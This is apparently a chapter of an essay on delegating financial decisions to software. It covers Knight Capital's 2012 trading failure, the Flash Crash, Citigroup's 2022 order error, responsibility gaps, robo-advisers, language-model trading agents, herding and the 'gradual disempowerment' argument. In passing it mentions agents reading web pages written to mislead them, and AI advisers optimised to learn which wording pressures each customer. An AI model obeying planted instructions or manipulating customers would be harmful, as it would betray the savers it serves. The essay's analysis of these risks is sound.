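When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and so kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

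Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some people trading those stocks got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones.

### Warnings that stopped nothing

Knight had an early chance to find the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

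Once trading began, senior staff could see a large position building in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, lagged when the market was busy and gave no automatic alerts. It did not display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

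Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that pace, an automatic stop set at $2 million would have halted the trading in about a second.

Instead, Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting would have held up genuine customer orders, and in a crisis that is a reason to try one more repair first. If a firm decides beforehand when to disconnect, its staff do not have to weigh this up while losses are mounting, which at Knight averaged $10 million a minute.

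### The market access rule

Knight had broken a rule that was less than two years old. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or that let customers trade through their connection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject, before they reach the market, orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate another order.

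The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to the customer whose trading they are meant to limit. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees had believed the same and signed similar statements.

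They were wrong mainly because of what the reviews had left out. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

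The rule made a named person accountable for the controls, but it could not ensure that this person knew much about them. Better wording in the certificate would not have revealed the problem on the eighth server. The chief executive's signature is useful mainly if it leads someone to ask the engineers how the system could fail and what would stop it.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The payment was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades.

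### Did anyone at Knight have meaningful control?

Meaningful human control requires a system to track the relevant human reasons, which Knight's system failed to do. The firm's only reason for sending these orders was to get customers their shares. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers already had them, but that information never reached SMARS, so it kept sending orders.

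Tracking depends on whether a system serves the purpose behind its instructions, so a program can follow every instruction exactly and still fail to track that purpose. SMARS arguably did respond to Knight, because the flag was an instruction and the program executed it, but Knight had written that instruction for a different piece of code.

Tracing requires a person who understood the system, which is harder to assess because so many people were involved. Someone moved the counter in 2005, someone else decided to reuse the flag, a technician missed a server, and managers approved reviews that ignored SMARS. As far as the SEC's findings show, nobody knew both that Power Peg was still on the eighth server and that it could no longer stop by itself. Even the engineers trying to repair the system removed the working code, which showed that they did not understand what the system was doing. On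 a strict reading, then, tracing failed as well.

But this ignorance was avoidable. SMARS was ordinary software that did what its code specified. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and a simple second check in July 2012 the missed server. If Knight had given someone the job, that person could have understood the system well enough to answer for it, at very little expense.

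### Control without approving each trade

Requiring a person to approve each trade would not have been a practical safeguard for Knight. If each approval took five seconds, approving that morning's 4 million trades as they happened would have required about 7,400 people. These reviewers might well have approved every trade, because an order for a few hundred shares looks normal. The problem was the number of orders, which a person looking at one order at a time cannot see.

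People can control trading at this speed only by making decisions in advance. They can limit how much a program may buy or sell, set the conditions for pausing trading, and give someone the means and authority to switch the program off. A firm can limit its own orders. An exchange cannot tell which orders a firm intended, but it can pause the whole market when prices fall too fast.

A pause of this kind helped end the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on how it happened. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9%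 of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule works well enough in a calm market, where heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. In a panic, trading can be heavy because everyone is trying to sell. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If frightened traders passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000 a minute, it would try to sell 9,000, even though buyers were disappearing. The company presumably did not want to sell at just any price, but the program, like SMARS, kept following its instructions after they had stopped serving their purpose.

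High-frequency traders could not absorb sales on this scale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they traded during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts.

By 2:45 p.m. orders to buy the E-mini had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next one. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new opening price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

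The timing is good evidence that the pause helped stop the fall, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and has an obvious interest in defending the pause, says that it gave traders time to place the orders the market needed. The trade association FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* reports more mixed findings by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

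The pause also protected only one market. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if there were important news to digest, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

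Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is collapsing, and no person decided to stop trading that afternoon. People had exercised control earlier by choosing what would trigger the pause and how long it would last. The pause worked without any person or program having to identify the cause of the fall. Knight needed the same kind of stop because its staff could see that something was wrong long before they knew what it was.

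### The trader who typed in the wrong box

People make enormous trading errors too. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

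The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, so the software had valued each unit at minus one dollar. The field that should have shown $444 billion showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A final window showed the remaining order's value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

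Citigroup's automatic controls did much better, though not well enough.

| What happened to the order | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Blocked by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Rejected when it reached the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | $25 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

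The amount sold was only 0.3% of the mistaken order, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Its New York desk had a $4 billion limit on the total value of such an order, which would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup had introduced that limit in New York in 2013 but never in London.

The staff monitoring trading did not stop the order. The usual team was away, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, staff on that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why, without realising that Citigroup was selling. Another monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after it was over.

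The trader was the first to notice that something was wrong. A risk screen should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain if shares rose, but it showed a large and growing bet that they would fall. The trader found the mistake in the order and cancelled it 14 minutes after placing it.

The same trader wrongly approved the order and then corrected it. The trader approved it because a number looked right and because the trader was used to clicking through warnings, or at least acted that way. The correction worked because a different screen showed the overall result, and because Citigroup's algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which left time to act. Power Peg, by contrast, traded as fast as it could. A firm can help people catch mistakes by making large orders trade slowly.

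People also have to maintain limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% so that the control would not keep interrupting normal trading. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later, when Citigroup sold more than it would have under the old threshold.

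The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Both fines were for the firm's failure to control its trading, not for one person's typing mistake.

### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

A typing mistake can be traced to the person who made it, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some machines can cause harm for which no person is fairly responsible. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can meet that condition. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias thought it unrealistic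 to give up such machines, so he believed society would have to face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Knight's case doesn't fit this description, because Power Peg did not learn. A trading program that develops its own strategy would fit better. It might learn to make money by placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled, which misleads other traders about demand, and its designers may never have thought of this.

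Even then, they could have foreseen that the program might do something they had not thought of. A firm does not need to predict each order to be responsible for letting a program trade without a limit. This greatly narrows Matthias's responsibility gap for large losses, but some of the gap remains because the program might mislead other traders with small orders that never come near a limit. It would be unfair to blame designers for that if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

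The law can make a firm pay for losses its trading program causes even if no one was at fault, just as employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. This seems fair, because the firm chose to use the program and keeps the profits. It works well for compensation as long as the firm has enough money. Knight's losses left it struggling to meet its capital requirements, and its parent company merged with another trading firm eleven months later. If the fault had lasted all day, Knight might have had little left to pay anyone else, which is a good reason to require limits beforehand as well as payment afterwards.

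In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers several things, some of which liability can miss, and that a machine can undermine one without affecting the others.

One possible responsibility gap concerns culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. The Knight case doesn't show a real gap of this kind. The technician's slip was small, but managers had connected a powerful program to the market without an automatic stop, and they could easily have known that this was dangerous. Blame is spread among many people, so it is hard to say how much each deserves, but this also happens in organisational failures that don't involve software.

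Moral accountability is people's ability to understand and explain their own part in what happened. Knight's staff lacked it for the 45 minutes when they could not explain what their own system was doing. They could recover it afterwards by reading the code, but staff who use a model that learns might never be able to explain what it did.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe public accountability, meaning that citizens can get an explanation from those who exercise power over them. They mainly have public bodies in mind, but a broker that handles a tenth of stock market trading owes the public some explanation too. The SEC's order provided one, although it charged only the firm and did not name the people who made the decisions.

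The last gap is in active responsibility, which people have when they know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it. Knight shows this gap most clearly, because nobody had the job of checking the eighth server or reading the 97 emails, and nobody had clear instructions to disconnect the system. Making the firm liable would not have closed the gap, because Knight already stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars of its own and still didn't take these precautions. The market access rule deals with the gap more directly by requiring particular controls and a person to vouch for them, though Knight obtained a signature without having the required controls in place.

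In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He considers decisions in which every option sacrifices something important, so that even someone who chooses well may suffer guilt and blame. Letting a machine decide could spare people some of that burden. In the spring of 2020, a banker choosing which of two struggling firms got the last of the government's emergency loans might have welcomed that relief. But somebody would still have had to choose the rule the machine followed, and the firm that missed out could reasonably ask that person to justify it.

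Danaher's argument does not excuse Knight, since checking a server involves no tragic choice. His earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), is more relevant. He warned that when a machine does harm, people still want someone to punish, and may pick someone who does not deserve it. At Knight the easiest target would have been the technician who missed the server, though anyone might have made that mistake and the firm did not require a second person to check the work.

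## Savers and funds that let software invest

Knight's customers had already chosen their shares, and its software only had to find a seller. Many savers let software choose the investments too. Unlike the electrician whose bank refused her a loan, or the patients whose insurer stopped paying, these savers chose to delegate and are risking their own money, so letting a machine decide should be least likely to do harm here.

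### A portfolio tool in India

In July 2015 an Indian brokerage firm gave its customers a free robo-adviser (software that gives investment advice and often carries it out) called Portfolio Optimizer. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied who used it and what happened to their investments. The figures below come from the researchers' 2018 working paper of the same title.

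The tool loaded the shares a customer already owned and used three years of daily prices to estimate how much each share's price swung and how closely the shares moved together. It then calculated the mix with the best expected return for its risk. It could also include as many as 15 widely traded shares that the brokerage had picked. A customer who liked the result could place all the trades with one click.

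Owning more shares reduces risk because they don't all fall at once. Suppose a customer divides her money equally among n shares. Each has the same volatility, the usual measure of how much a price swings in a year, and each pair has the same correlation. Then:

portfolio volatility = share volatility × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the correlation between them is 0.3, a portfolio of two shares has a volatility of 32%, five have 27%, ten have 24% and twenty have 23%. A tool like this can therefore help someone who owns one share a lot, but someone who owns ten very little.

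The results mostly followed this pattern. Customers who had owned one or two shares roughly doubled that number on average, although only about 38% of them increased it. This group's volatility fell the most, and its returns improved relative to the market. Customers who had owned more than ten shares ended up with slightly fewer and did no better, yet traded more and paid more in fees. Butt's digest summary of the published article (2019) also reports no change in performance for investors who were already diversified.

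The customers who chose the tool were not the ones who needed it most. They were similar to other customers in age and sex, but had more money invested, owned more shares and logged in about 50% more often.

The tool also reduced some well-known mistakes. The disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost in the hope that they will recover, shrank by about 30% among users. Their tendency to sell their best performers fell by about a quarter. Buying shares because they had just gone up fell by only about 1%, but these customers had rarely done that before. Some of the improvement may have come from the tool choosing some of the trades itself, rather than from customers learning to avoid the mistakes.

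People who start using a portfolio tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned customers to promote the tool, and compared customers who answered and used it during the call with those who didn't pick up. Mistakes fell in this comparison too, and people with few shares again bought more, but the fall in volatility disappeared. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since lower risk is the main reason to diversify. The comparison also leaves out customers who answered but declined the tool, so it may overstate the benefits, because the tool's users in the comparison were all people who liked the idea.

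### The mistakes human advisers make

To test the common complaint that human advisers recommend whatever earns them the most commission, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero looked at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. They report in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021) that the advisers, like their clients, traded too often, chased past returns, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little. Both groups earned net returns of roughly −3% a year. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry and had no clients to persuade.

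Much of the bad advice was apparently sincere, and banning commissions will not stop an adviser who believes in an expensive fund from recommending it. Software can also contain sincere mistakes, because people design it. The Indian tool estimated returns from only three years of prices, so it probably favoured shares that had recently risen, which is close to the trend-chasing it was supposed to reduce. But a firm that finds such a fault can correct it for every customer at once, as it can with a biased lending model.

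Automated advice can also be cheap. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* examines a Vanguard service that combines automation with some human contact and relies mainly on low-cost index funds, which track a market. The advice costs 0.30% a year or less, so a customer with $20,000 pays at most $60 a year, plus the funds' own charges.

Many people seem ready, perhaps too ready, to trust investment advice from software. *Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) describes a survey experiment in which Americans significantly preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human expert's, even for important investment decisions. They still preferred the algorithm after its advice had turned out badly.

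That seems to contradict the experiment with European bank staff, who mostly ignored their software, and work by the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst, which Packin discusses. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make imperfect forecasts were less likely to use it, even if its forecasts had been better than theirs. The findings may be compatible, though, because the bank staff and Dietvorst's participants could use their own judgement instead, which people tend to overrate. Packin's participants were choosing between an algorithm and another person, and bankers do badly in surveys of which professions people trust.

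Packin worries most that people who trust an algorithm stop looking for a second opinion. She suggests that a different algorithm could supply one, provided it uses different data and assumptions. Two apps built on the same language model may make the same mistake, so a saver who checks one against the other may not catch it.

### When is consent enough?

If a saver may let a relative invest her money, there seems to be little reason to stop her from using a program that does the job better. But her agreement means little if she doesn't understand it, can't get out of it, or is relying on an adviser that serves someone else's interests.

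A saver needs to know what the software may do with her money, what it costs, how much she could lose and whether anyone will compensate her if it goes wrong. She doesn't need to understand the formula for volatility. Many people don't know whether they would be compensated. In a survey of 5,026 British adults commissioned by the FCA for its Mills Review, about 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but only around two in five knew how much protection they would have if they relied on it. One person in a focus group wondered whether users had "signed this secret waiver".

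The power to withdraw protects a saver only if she notices that something is wrong. She would notice if the software lost half her money in a week, but a small shortfall is harder to detect. Suppose the software earns one percentage point a year less, on average, than a cheap index fund, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points. In many years the software will do better than the fund. After T years, the uncertainty in the average gap is 5/√T points, so it would take 100 years for a one-point gap to be twice the uncertainty. She can't detect the shortfall from her own results before she retires, so she needs to know the fees and the method at the start.

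An employee whose company puts her into a pension scheme may be unable to withdraw her money for decades, and the scheme's trustees choose who invests it. If they hire a manager who uses software, she has hardly consented to that. Her protection depends on whether the trustees understand the arrangement and can end it.

Conflicts of interest can also persist after automation. The Indian brokerage charged nothing for its tool but earned fees whenever customers traded, and its diversified customers traded more without doing better. D'Acunto and colleagues say the brokerage promoted the tool simply as a free service, so it may not have intended to increase trading, but it still gained from the extra trades. The Mills Review warns of a more deliberate conflict, in which an AI adviser seems neutral but its owner has optimised it for sales. Such software could learn which wording persuades each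 customer and use it when she is most likely to give in.

If a saver understands the arrangement, can leave it and has an adviser without conflicts of interest, I see little reason to object to what the software does with her own money. These conditions are harder to meet when she does not know in advance what kind of thing the software will do.

### Agents that choose and trade

Suppose the electrician puts 60% of her £20,000 savings into a share fund and 40% into a bond fund, and tells a program to restore those proportions every three months. If shares fall by 20% and bonds stay where they are, she will have £9,600 in shares and £8,000 in bonds. Anyone who knows her rule can work out beforehand that the program will then buy £960 of shares.

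Suppose a saver gives a language-model agent access to her account and asks it to grow her savings without taking big risks. When shares fall by 20%, the agent might buy more, sell everything or borrow money to bet on a recovery. It has to decide what counts as a big risk and which news matters. Its decisions might change if she phrased the request differently or the supplier updated the model. It might also read a web page that someone wrote to mislead agents. She has therefore consented only to a way of choosing trades, whereas with a fixed rule she would have consented to the trades themselves, at least in outline.

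The Mills Review describes increasing AI autonomy through five roles for the human. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, a *collaborator* plans and acts alongside it, a *consultant* gives guidance while the AI takes the lead, an *approver* authorises important steps, and an *observer* only monitors what the AI does within agreed limits. These roles are useful for describing how involved a person is, but they leave out how much the software may decide. The electrician is an observer in both examples above, yet she leaves far more decisions to the agent than to the fixed rule.

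She can regain some control by narrowing the agent's authority. She could forbid it to borrow, restrict it to a short list of funds and cap how much it trades each week, much as a broker caps its trading software. For consumer finance, the Mills Review similarly recommends that people give agents advance permission that is limited in scope and can be revoked. It warns that agreeing once at the start may not be enough for software that then makes thousands of small decisions.

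In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own AI agents, which can trade according to criteria the customer has set. In the British survey, 36% of adults said they would definitely or probably use AI that made recommendations about their finances. The share fell to 30% for AI that asked permission before each action and to 20% for AI that acted alone on preset instructions or goals.

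Tests published so far give savers little reason to rush into letting software invest for them. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested language-model trading strategies that had looked successful over short periods and with only a few shares. Much of their advantage disappeared when they were tested on more than 100 shares over two decades. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell. Tests on past prices can also make a language model look better than it is, because its training data may show which companies later did well.

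A trial with real money avoids that problem. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Two weeks of trading volatile cryptocurrencies with borrowed money mostly tests luck, so the ranking means very little. But the losses show how quickly an agent with permission to borrow can lose someone's savings. Newer models have since replaced all six and may trade better, but a saver would need a much longer record to know.

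### When everyone's software sells

A saver can consent to risks to her own money, but not on behalf of others who own the same shares. This matters when many investors use similar software, because a choice that is sensible for each of them can harm them all.

Suppose ten pension funds own shares in the same companies. Any fund that uses a particular risk model sells £100 million of shares to limit its losses each time prices fall by another 5%, and each of these sales lowers prices by 0.5%. If only one fund uses the model, its sale lowers prices slightly and the selling stops. If five use it, prices fall by another 2.5%, which is still too little to trigger more sales. If all ten use it, they sell £1 billion of shares, prices fall by another 5%, and they all sell again.

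None of the ten funds has made a mistake that its own trustees could easily detect. The rule would protect each fund's members if the other funds didn't follow it too, but each sale lowers the price to which the other funds' models react. Lenders that share a model all refuse the same applicants, but one lender's refusal does not make the next applicant a worse risk.

In real markets, bargain hunters buy when prices fall too far, so most declines stop. Funds that make the same trades don't always cause harm. If a company has falsified its accounts, every fund should sell its shares, and the price should fall quickly. The danger comes from selling that reflects no information about the companies.

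Something like this probably happened in August 2007, when many hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods suffered sudden losses. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained nearly 6% on the fourth. They suggest that one large fund had to sell quickly, which hurt other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. The quick rebound fits this explanation, since bad news about the companies would have kept prices down. But Khandani and Lo inferred this without seeing the funds' trading records.

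Evidence from currency markets is more reassuring. Alain Chaboud and colleagues (2014) used data that identified which trades came from computers. The computers' strategies were highly correlated, but on average this did not seem to make the market work worse, and prices became more efficient in some respects. However, herding does most of its damage on a few bad days, which an average can hide.

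Language models may herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had models repeat classic experiments in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than human participants had. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, as real investors presumably would, the models could be led to herd in cases where following others was the profitable choice.

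The experiment tests whether models copy other traders, but models could cause the spiral among the ten pension funds without copying anyone, if they all reacted in the same way to the same fall in prices. Alpha Arena gives weak evidence against this, because six models with the same instructions and data ended up with very different results. But those models came from six different companies, and much of that variety will disappear if most investors choose agents built on two or three leading models.

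Agents could also move savings between banks. The Mills Review suggests that, if enough people delegate this task, money could move continuously as each agent looks for the best deal for its owner. It mainly expects this to affect prices and products. But banks lend out most of what savers deposit, and they rely on most customers being too busy to switch whenever a rival pays slightly more interest. If 500,000 agents each moved £10,000 out of a bank on the same afternoon, it would lose £5 billion in deposits over a difference in interest worth perhaps £10 a year to each customer.

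### The British argument over "wait and see"

In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. The MPs wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks caused by automated systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. They also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

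A stress test would help against herding only if it covered many firms at once. In the example, a fund that tested its risk model alone would find that its sale lowered prices by 0.5% and conclude that the model was safe. A regulator that tested all ten models against the same fall in prices would see the spiral.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" criticism on behalf of the Bank. The Treasury and the FCA also rejected it, and the authorities stressed in their responses that existing rules already apply to AI (*Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, Financial Institutions News, 2026).

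Three months after the Bank's reply, the Mills Review partly supported both sides. It concluded that the existing rules were sound and did not need replacing, but that they would come under strain as people moved from making decisions to approving or observing them. It also said that supervisors who look at one firm at a time cannot see risks that come from shared models. So the rules can apply to every firm that uses AI, as the authorities say, and still miss part of the danger, as the Committee says.

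The review recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots to manage their money, because such chatbots often fall outside its rules. The FCA's board decides whether to act on the recommendations.

### Competition to delegate

Herding can cause harm within an afternoon, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a much slower way in which sensible choices could add up to a bad result. They argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy even if no AI system rebels and no single decision is obviously wrong.

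The argument begins with the claim that economies serve human needs because firms need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Institutions therefore have to take some notice when people quit, shop elsewhere or protest. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, including deciding what to invest in, institutions will need people less and find it easier to ignore them.

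Competition would then push firms to delegate even if their owners had doubts. Suppose a pension fund has people review its software's decisions, and this lowers its annual return from 5% to 4.5%. Over 30 years, £10,000 grows to about £43,200 at the higher rate and £37,500 at the lower one. Many savers will choose a fund that earns 5% without human review, and the cautious fund will have to drop its reviewers or lose customers. Each saver's choice is reasonable, but together these choices remove people from decisions about where capital goes.

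If wages also fall as a share of income, firms will earn a smaller share of their revenue from human spending. More investment may go to data centres, power stations and whatever else AI-run businesses buy. Voters could in theory correct this, but Kulveit and colleagues think economic power would shape politics and culture too. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens.

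One reply is that owners would keep their legal rights. Software that manages a pension does not own it, and the members are still entitled to the money. This reply is strong for people with savings, who could live well on the returns without ever looking at an investment decision, but weak for people who own nothing and depend on wages. A right is also less useful if the owner can't judge how to exercise it. If a saver's software agent chooses her fund, and the fund's agent votes her shares, she may have every right a shareholder has today without influencing any decision.

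Another reply is that people cannot lose control of the economy because nobody has ever controlled it. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices coordinate what millions of people know without central direction, and that a central planner could not do as well. But Hayek's market responds to what people know and want because people do the buying and selling. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose that influence, which does not require anyone to be in charge. If people made only a tenth of all purchases, prices would still coordinate the economy, but mostly around something other than what people want.

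The argument also depends on a forecast that may be wrong: that AI will replace most human labour and people will accept the consequences for years without changing course. There is no clear sign of this in investment yet. Broadly autonomous agents are still rare in British finance, and software that rebalances a pension as its owner instructs arguably gives her more influence over her money than an adviser who ignores her instructions.

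Regulation could also stop funds from competing to replace people with software. If all pension funds had to keep human reviewers, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by doing so. They might still lose customers to funds abroad, and the FCA would face some of the same pressure because it has a legal objective to support Britain's international competitiveness and growth.

Regulators may also have to delegate to software to keep up. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor firms almost continuously, because human supervisors could not follow so many automated decisions, but says people should still decide when to intervene. That would preserve human influence only if those people have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software's output. Many of the bank staff and doctors who sign off automated decisions lack that time and knowledge.

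## Whether delegation is wrong in itself

Savers may lose money by trusting software, and similar software may make markets less stable, but these objections are about the results. Someone could accept that the results are good and still think that a machine should not make the decision. To examine that view, we need a case in which nothing else has gone wrong.

### The clerk test

Maya and Tom each ask the same bank for £12,000. The bank refuses anyone whose debt payments, including those on the new loan, would exceed half their income. For both of them the figure would be 55%. Both refusals are correct in that neither could have kept up the payments. Both letters give the same reason and the same phone number for appealing to a manager, who can overturn the refusal. The only difference is that a clerk, who must follow the rule, handled Maya's application, while software handled Tom's. If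 delegating decisions to machines is wrong in itself, Tom has lost something that Maya has not.

This is a fair test only if the clerk has no discretion. If we compared Tom's software with an experienced loan officer who could lend to anyone she liked, we might blame the software for a problem that a printed rulebook would also have.

Perhaps a machine can never refuse someone for the same reasons a person would. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), an article about AI judges, raises a similar doubt. It argues that a valid decision has to rest on the right reasons, whereas even a machine that accurately predicts the right ruling does so from correlations. A judge who could reliably pick out guilty defendants by their shoes would not be giving them a trial, because their shoes are not a reason to convict them.

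Tom's software avoids this problem because it applies only the bank's rule. A machine-learning model might not, since the reasons in its refusal letters can be plausible reconstructions. How much this matters depends on what the decision is for. A lender wants a forecast, and a correlation is a good basis for one, even if it baffles the applicant. A health insurer has promised to pay for necessary treatment, so a patient is entitled to a decision about whether she needs the treatment, not about how soon patients like her usually go home. But a doctor who simply copied the forecast would fail her in the same way as the software.

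### Dignity

The claim that machine decisions offend human dignity is most familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Linda Eggert's *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'* (2024) raises dignity as one of three problems with that idea, along with compliance and responsibility. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that all three also arise in finance, but they do not explain what the dignity problem would be there. Applied to Tom, the argument might run as follows:

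1. Decisions that seriously affect a person's life should come from someone who can recognise that person as a being whose life matters.
2. Only a being with feelings can do this.
3. Software has no feelings.
4. So the bank wrongs Tom by letting software refuse him, even if the refusal is correct.

*Moral zombies* (Carissa Véliz, 2021) supports the claims about feelings. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the weak without feeling anything. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like.

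Véliz thinks today's algorithms resemble such zombies in some of the tasks they perform. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The person's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it wants nothing and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Véliz concedes that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims algorithms are sentient.

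If she is right, the software can't be responsible for refusing Tom, so a person has to be, though that person need not be present when it happens. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set in advance can keep responsibility and control clear even for weapons that attack without human supervision. Systems that learn may still leave some gaps in responsibility, but Tom was refused under his bank's own rule, and the bank could foresee what that rule would do.

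To show that the bank *wrongs* Tom, we also need the claim that serious decisions must come from a being who can recognise him as a person. The clerk's case makes this claim hard to defend. She can recognise Maya as a person, but she isn't allowed to act on it, and she may not even have looked up from the form. Cigna's doctors could recognise their patients as people too, but they reportedly didn't open the files. Requiring the decision-maker to actually recognise the applicant would rule out a great deal of human administration, but if the ability alone is enough, it's unclear what good it did Maya.

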